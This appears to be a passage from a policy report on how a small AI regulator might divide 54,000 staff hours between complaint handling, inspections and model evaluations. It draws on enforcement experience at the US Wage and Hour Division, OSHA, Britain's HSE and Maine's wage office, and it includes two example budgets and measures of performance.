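Evaluation leads by so little that many plausible changes to the inputs would reverse the result. Because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs, halving the chance of success has the same effect as halving the harm prevented, so the result depends most on the input the regulator knows least about.

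Staff can learn the hours from timesheets and the success rates from their own files, but they have no record of how much harm a dangerous model would have done if nobody had tested it. One competent official could estimate 40 units and another 40,000, so for a body that supervises developers of advanced models, this estimate usually determines whether the next hour should go to complaints or inspections. It should count only harm that the developer wouldn't have prevented itself. If developers would have found and fixed half of the problems before anyone was hurt, the 400 units become 200, and complaints are the better use of the next hour.

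General deterrence matters more when there are thousands of firms. Suppose 1,000 employers read about a case against a biased screening tool, and each becomes one percentage point less likely to commit a similar violation worth 10 units. That prevents 100 units elsewhere and makes the complaint investigation eleven times as valuable. If a successful evaluation has the same effect on 29 other developers, each with 400 units at stake, it prevents another 116 units and becomes only 1.3 times as valuable.

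Employers learn more from the first few cases on a subject than from later ones, so the regulator should count a large deterrent effect for those first cases and a small one for the rest.

Comparing complaints and inspections on a single measure can mislead. *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil 2010) examined the records of the Wage and Hour Division. Between 2003 and 2008, the division found no violation in 20.7% of its complaint investigations and 30.7% of those it started itself. Complaint investigations therefore had a higher success rate, but they did much worse on the amounts recovered. When investigators found unpaid wages, the average was $5,615 in complaint cases and $18,025 in cases the division started itself.

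But the average for complaints includes many small disputes that staff settled by phone. Without them, the gap shrinks to $4,608. Multiplying the remaining averages by how often each kind of investigation found unpaid wages gives roughly $10,000 for a complaint and $10,800 for an investigation the division started. The years covered differ slightly, and the hours per case may differ too, so these figures don't show that either was the better use of time.

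### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that staff know which complaint is most worth investigating next, so someone has to read them all first. Triage therefore takes a minimum number of staff hours, regardless of how much the investigations find.

The regulator also needs to reserve hours for emergencies, which it can't schedule. HSE's *Staff days committed to inspection activity* (2006) reports that after an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) spent 643 unplanned staff days on the investigation by the end of the following March. That was about 3% of the time the responsible directorate had planned for inspections and investigations that year. At seven and a half hours a day, it would be about 4,800 hours, or 9% of the example body's staff hours for the year. A small body needs a proportionally larger reserve because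 an emergency takes as much work to investigate however few staff the body has.

Some checks should be random, even though they find fewer problems than targeted checks, because they show what targeting misses. That information helps the regulator make better decisions next year, a benefit it would overlook if it compared only this year's yields.

The rule has a similar problem with expertise, which a team builds through practice. If a new team takes 3,000 hours over its first evaluation, the yield is 0.027 units per hour, and a regulator following the rule would move the team back to complaints. If the team needed only 1,000 hours by its tenth evaluation, the yield would rise to 0.08, but a regulator that judges evaluation by its first year may end the work before then. Hours also aren't fully interchangeable, since a paralegal can't run a cybersecurity test and a machine-learning specialist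 may be slow at drafting decisions. The division of hours is therefore partly a decision about whom to hire.

Legal duties take priority over the rule, but officials can still estimate how much is lost by meeting them. If the law requires moving 5,000 hours from evaluation to complaints, the loss is about 79 units (5,000 times the difference between the two yields). Legislators should know this figure when they decide whether to impose such a duty. They may reasonably think that giving every complainant an answer justifies the loss, because a person whom a firm has wronged has a claim to attention that doesn't depend on how many others a test might protect.

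### OSHA's order and Britain's 60:40 target

Few agencies compare yields explicitly. Many use a priority order, such as OSHA's, which puts imminent danger first, then deaths, then complaints, and programmed inspections last. Follow-up visits to check that employers have fixed a violation generally come before programmed inspections and before unprogrammed ones where OSHA doesn't expect a serious hazard.

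The top of this ranking would suit an AI regulator. A report that an AI agent is breaking into a hospital's computers should interrupt everything, and an incident that has already hurt people should come soon after. Below that, a strict order conflicts with the equal-yield rule because it puts even the least promising complaint ahead of the most valuable planned inspection. An AI regulator that followed this order would investigate its hundredth complaint about refund advice before testing a powerful new model.

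This problem is smaller at OSHA because some complaints don't qualify for an inspection, and managers can set aside resources for programmed campaigns if they document the reason.

Unless a regulator reserves a share of staff hours for inspections, reactive work can crowd them out. A minister told the British Parliament that preventive inspections by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had fallen from 116,652 to 75,237 in five years because investigations had become more numerous and complex (Hansard, 2002). Investigations rose by about 10,000 over that period, so HSE carried out roughly four fewer inspections for each additional investigation.

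HSE's main inspection directorate later aimed to spend 60% of its time on proactive work, which it defined as inspection, advice and work on standards. Fidderman's *MPs stuck in groundhog day* gives the actual figure for 2006/07 as 51%. HSE said that its enforcement policy dictated much of the work. A parliamentary committee was disappointed and asked it to publish evidence on the "optimal" mix. HSE's chief executive told the committee that there was no evidence base even for the right number of inspectors, and that he couldn't see how to get one. If an agency with nearly 1,400 inspectors couldn't say what the best division was, a new AI regulator should treat its first attempt as a guess.

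### Strategic enforcement

US wage enforcement officials have tried to choose industries before choosing cases. Under this approach, called strategic enforcement, an agency concentrates on places where violations are widespread, workers are unlikely to complain, and the agency has a good chance of changing the whole industry. In 2011 the Wage and Hour Division listed 20 priority industries and set goals for its regional and local offices. GAO found that those industries' share of the division's minimum wage and overtime cases rose from 75% in 2014 to 80% in 2019.

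That share includes complaints from the priority industries as well as inspections the division chose to make. *Introduction to Strategic Enforcement* (Goldman, 2018) stresses that strategic enforcement is broader than proactive investigation, and that an agency with little legal freedom to refuse complaints can still decide how thoroughly to investigate each one. An AI authority could therefore use this approach even if complaints took most of its time.

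To guide those decisions, Weil proposes sorting industries by whether they have more or fewer complaints and violations than average. An AI authority could handle a typical complaint with a letter if the industry has many complaints but few violations. In an industry with many violations but few complaints, it could respond to a single complaint with a full inspection.

Weil also recommends treating complaints from a priority industry as one project. In hotels, for example, investigators would record the owner, the brand and the management company in each case, so that they could spot the same violations at hotels with different owners. An AI regulator could similarly record which vendor's tool each employer used, because ten complaints about ten employers might all concern the same software.

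Repeated small cases can achieve little. Alaska's labour department investigated a group of Mexican restaurants six times after complaints and recovered $29,954 in wages, but the restaurants didn't appear to change their pay practices. CLASP's *Labor Standards Enforcement Webinar* (2017) describes how the department then opened its own investigation across the companies. It first asked whether the problem was company-wide, whether there was good evidence of it, how serious it was, and what period and how many businesses it covered. An AI regulator could use the same questions to decide when a series of complaints justifies a wider inspection.

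Maine's wage office is much smaller than the example body, with five inspectors and one specialist who settles disputes by talking to both sides. In 2025 the office received 4,459 requests for help that front-line staff couldn't resolve, according to the Maine Department of Labor's *Annual Report on Wage and Hour Complaints and Violations in 2025* (2026). Staff judged 853 of them to be possible cases and investigated 493, of which 202 (41%) involved a violation. They asked, among other things, whether a child was involved, how many workers were affected, and whether the worker could resolve the problem alone. When the office fully adopted strategic enforcement in July 2025, it had to assign fewer complaints to make time for its own inspections. Even an office of six can therefore reserve time for proactive work, but only if it accepts that some complainants will get less help.

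### Two budgets of 54,000 hours

The two budgets below apply these ideas to the example regulator. In the first, it supervises about 30 developers of advanced models. In the second, it oversees thousands of firms that use AI to hire, lend or set prices. The workloads are invented, and a real regulator would replace them with its own.

| Activity | Supervisor of 30 developers | Hours | Authority for thousands of firms | Hours |
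|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and short replies | 1,000 complaints at 1 hour | 1,000 | 3,000 complaints at 1.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Complaint investigations | 20 at 80 hours | 1,600 | 150 at 80 hours | 12,000 |
| Insider tips and incident reports | 80 at 50 hours | 4,000 | 100 at 30 hours | 3,000 |
| Planned visits | 30 at 200 hours | 6,000 | 100 at 60 hours | 6,000 |
| Self-audits | None | 0 | 600 at 5 hours | 3,000 |
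| Random checks | 15 at 100 hours | 1,500 | 60 at 60 hours | 3,600 |
| Model evaluations | 8 new ones at 1,500 hours, 60 repeats at 50 hours | 15,000 | 2 at 1,500 hours | 3,000 |
| Penalty cases and publicity | 3 at 2,000 hours | 6,000 | 12 at 400 hours | 4,800 |
| Emergency reserve | One major incident | 5,000 | Several smaller ones | 2,000 |
| Training | 100 hours for each of 36 staff | 3,600 | 50 hours for each of 36 staff | 1,800 |
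| Guidance and management | | 10,300 | | 10,300 |
| **Total** | | **54,000** | | **54,000** |

The supervisor of developers spends 6,600 hours (12%) responding to reports and 22,500 (42%) on its own checks. The authority spends 19,500 hours (36%) on reports and 15,600 (29%) on checks. The remaining hours go to penalty cases, which can begin with a report or a check, and to the reserve, training, guidance and management.

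Most of the difference comes from complaints. Few members of the public can tell that a developer has skipped a safety test, so the first body expects fewer useful complaints and investigates only 20. The second hears from job applicants and borrowers who have been harmed, and investigates 150. It also spends half an hour longer triaging each complaint, because national authorities often have to reply to the complainant, particularly when personal data is involved.

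The first body allows 50 hours for each tip or incident report, and the second allows 30. Checking whether a developer ignored an alert can require a specialist to examine its logs, while an employee's tip about a hiring tool may need only a few documents and interviews.

Both bodies spend 6,000 hours on planned visits. The first visits every developer once, so it doesn't need risk scores to choose which to visit or self-audits to reach the rest. It uses its random checks on safety logs instead, examining 15 randomly chosen sets without warning. The second can visit only a small fraction of its firms. It visits 100 chosen by risk, sends self-audits to 600 more, and visits 60 at random to find out how common violations are and how much the other methods miss.

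Model evaluations take 28% of the first body's hours and less than 6% of the second's. The first body gives them more time because one dangerous model could do enormous harm, and complaints are unlikely to reveal it in time. This work takes the equivalent of ten full-time staff, which is feasible if 15 or 20 of the body's 36 staff have the skills. The second body tests only two widely used screening tools in depth, because a fault in either could affect applicants at hundreds of employers.

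Penalty cases against wealthy developers are likely to be long, so the first body plans for three cases and the second plans for 12 smaller ones. Publishing 12 cases on different subjects suits the second body because it influences firms it will never visit mainly through general deterrence. It could also focus on one sector at a time if it had too few hours to deter violations everywhere.

The first body keeps a larger emergency reserve because an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could take up most of its staff hours for the year. If the reserve is still unused by October, staff can spend those hours building tests. It also trains its staff for twice as long, because the tests change as quickly as the models.

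Both budgets could be badly wrong. If the first body received 9,000 complaints, triage alone would take 9,000 hours, and the body would have to shorten triage or cancel about a third of its own checks.

### Revising the division each year

Each year staff should record how many hours each activity took, what prompted it, and what it achieved. They should then look at the least promising work they accepted, because that is what they would give up. Suppose the 30 least promising complaint investigations took 2,400 hours and prevented an estimated 60 units of harm, or 0.025 per hour, while the two least promising evaluations took 3,000 hours and prevented 150 units, or 0.05 per hour. The regulator could then drop 19 such investigations next year to free enough hours for another evaluation.

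The regulator should make such changes gradually, because one year's results for rare, valuable work depend mostly on luck. If eight evaluations each have a 20% chance of success, all eight will find nothing about one year in six (0.8⁸ = 17%). Complaint results are steadier, since 150 investigations with a 30% chance of success each will almost always produce between 30 and 60 successes. A manager who judged each activity on the past year alone might cut evaluations after one unlucky year. Averaging results over three years helps prevent this, as does limiting any annual change to about 5% of total hours. If a new kind of danger appears, the regulator can change its allocation faster.

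The number of complaints closed is an especially poor guide. In 80 hours, an official could close 40 trivial complaints at two hours each or complete one difficult investigation that protects thousands of people. A target for closed complaints rewards closing the trivial ones. Weil similarly criticizes judging a wage agency by how much money it recovers. Investigators are on "a hamster wheel" if they collect unpaid wages but employers go on underpaying people.

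Case counts can also fall while penalties and recoveries rise. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Won More Wage-Hour Penalties on Less Enforcement* (2024), the Wage and Hour Division closed 17,300 cases in fiscal 2024, down from 20,215 the year before, while its penalties rose by nearly $10 million to $36 million. The following year it closed slightly fewer cases but recovered $259 million in back wages, the most since 2019 (HR Dive). Like case counts, the amounts recovered don't show on their own whether enforcement improved, because larger recoveries could result from better choices of case or worse conduct by employers.

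Changes in record-keeping can distort a count too. Complaints recorded by Maine's wage office rose from 286 in 2023 to 853 in 2025, partly because the office made complaining easier and partly because it had previously recorded a complaint only when an inspector took it on. Two-thirds of the individual violations it found over the same period concerned records, although these came from only 30% of the cases. An agency could therefore inflate its violation count by looking for more missing timesheets.

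Inspection counts have the same weakness. HSE now has a target of 14,000 inspections a year, which protects proactive work but doesn't show what that work achieves. The inspectors' union told Parliament that inspections under an earlier programme were steering its members towards areas where the record was already good. An AI regulator with a target for model evaluations could meet it by running easy tests on harmless models.

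Weil would judge enforcement by whether it concentrates on the worst problems, deters other firms, has lasting effects and changes whole industries. A small AI regulator could track these with a few measures:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of serious violations in random checks | Whether firms in general are complying better | A small sample can change by chance |
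| Share of violators that still comply a year later | Whether corrections last | Firms may prepare for the second visit |
| Hours per serious violation proved, for each activity | Where staff time finds the most | Hours also rise when violations become rarer |
| Serious violations in a sample of refused complaints | What triage misses | Complaint files may contain too little evidence |
| Share of serious incidents that outsiders revealed first | Whether developers report honestly | Outsiders can't see every incident |

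The regulator should still publish how many complaints it closed and how long people waited, because complainants deserve to know, but it shouldn't use those figures to decide how to divide staff hours between complaints and inspections.

### The case for each kind of body

Supporters of a mainly reactive body can point out that complaints contain information officials lack the resources to collect, and that complaint investigations often have a higher success rate than an agency's own checks. People with a real grievance get an answer. Officials have less room to pursue a disliked company or spare a favoured one, because outsiders set much of the agenda. A new regulator may also have no good risk data and nobody who can evaluate a model well. Its estimates of the harm that evaluations prevent would then be little more than guesses, and an official who likes testing models can always justify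 more testing by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

This argument is persuasive when victims can see the harm and identify the firm, and in a regulator's first year, when complaints may be its best guide to a new industry. It fails for violations that nobody outside the firm can notice.

Those violations are the first reason for a regulator to be mainly proactive. Weil cites a conservative estimate of 130 overtime violations for every complaint, and overtime is easier to notice than a flaw in a model's safeguards. No realistic number of staff could handle violations on that scale one report at a time. In May 2025 the Wage and Hour Division had 611 investigators for 11 million workplaces, or one for every 18,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wage Division Investigative Ranks Hit 52-Year Low Under Trump* (2025). The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research (2026) accordingly urges US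 states to move from reactive to proactive enforcement. A regulator also needs to protect proactive work deliberately, because complainants press for replies but nobody presses for inspections.

The case for proactive inspections seems clearly stronger for 30 developers of advanced models, since the regulator can visit them all and the worst harm might come without warning. For thousands of ordinary users of AI, neither approach is clearly better. If the regulator ignored complaints, it would lose its best source of leads on visible harm, but if it only answered complaints, it would rarely check the firms whose victims don't know that software made the decision.
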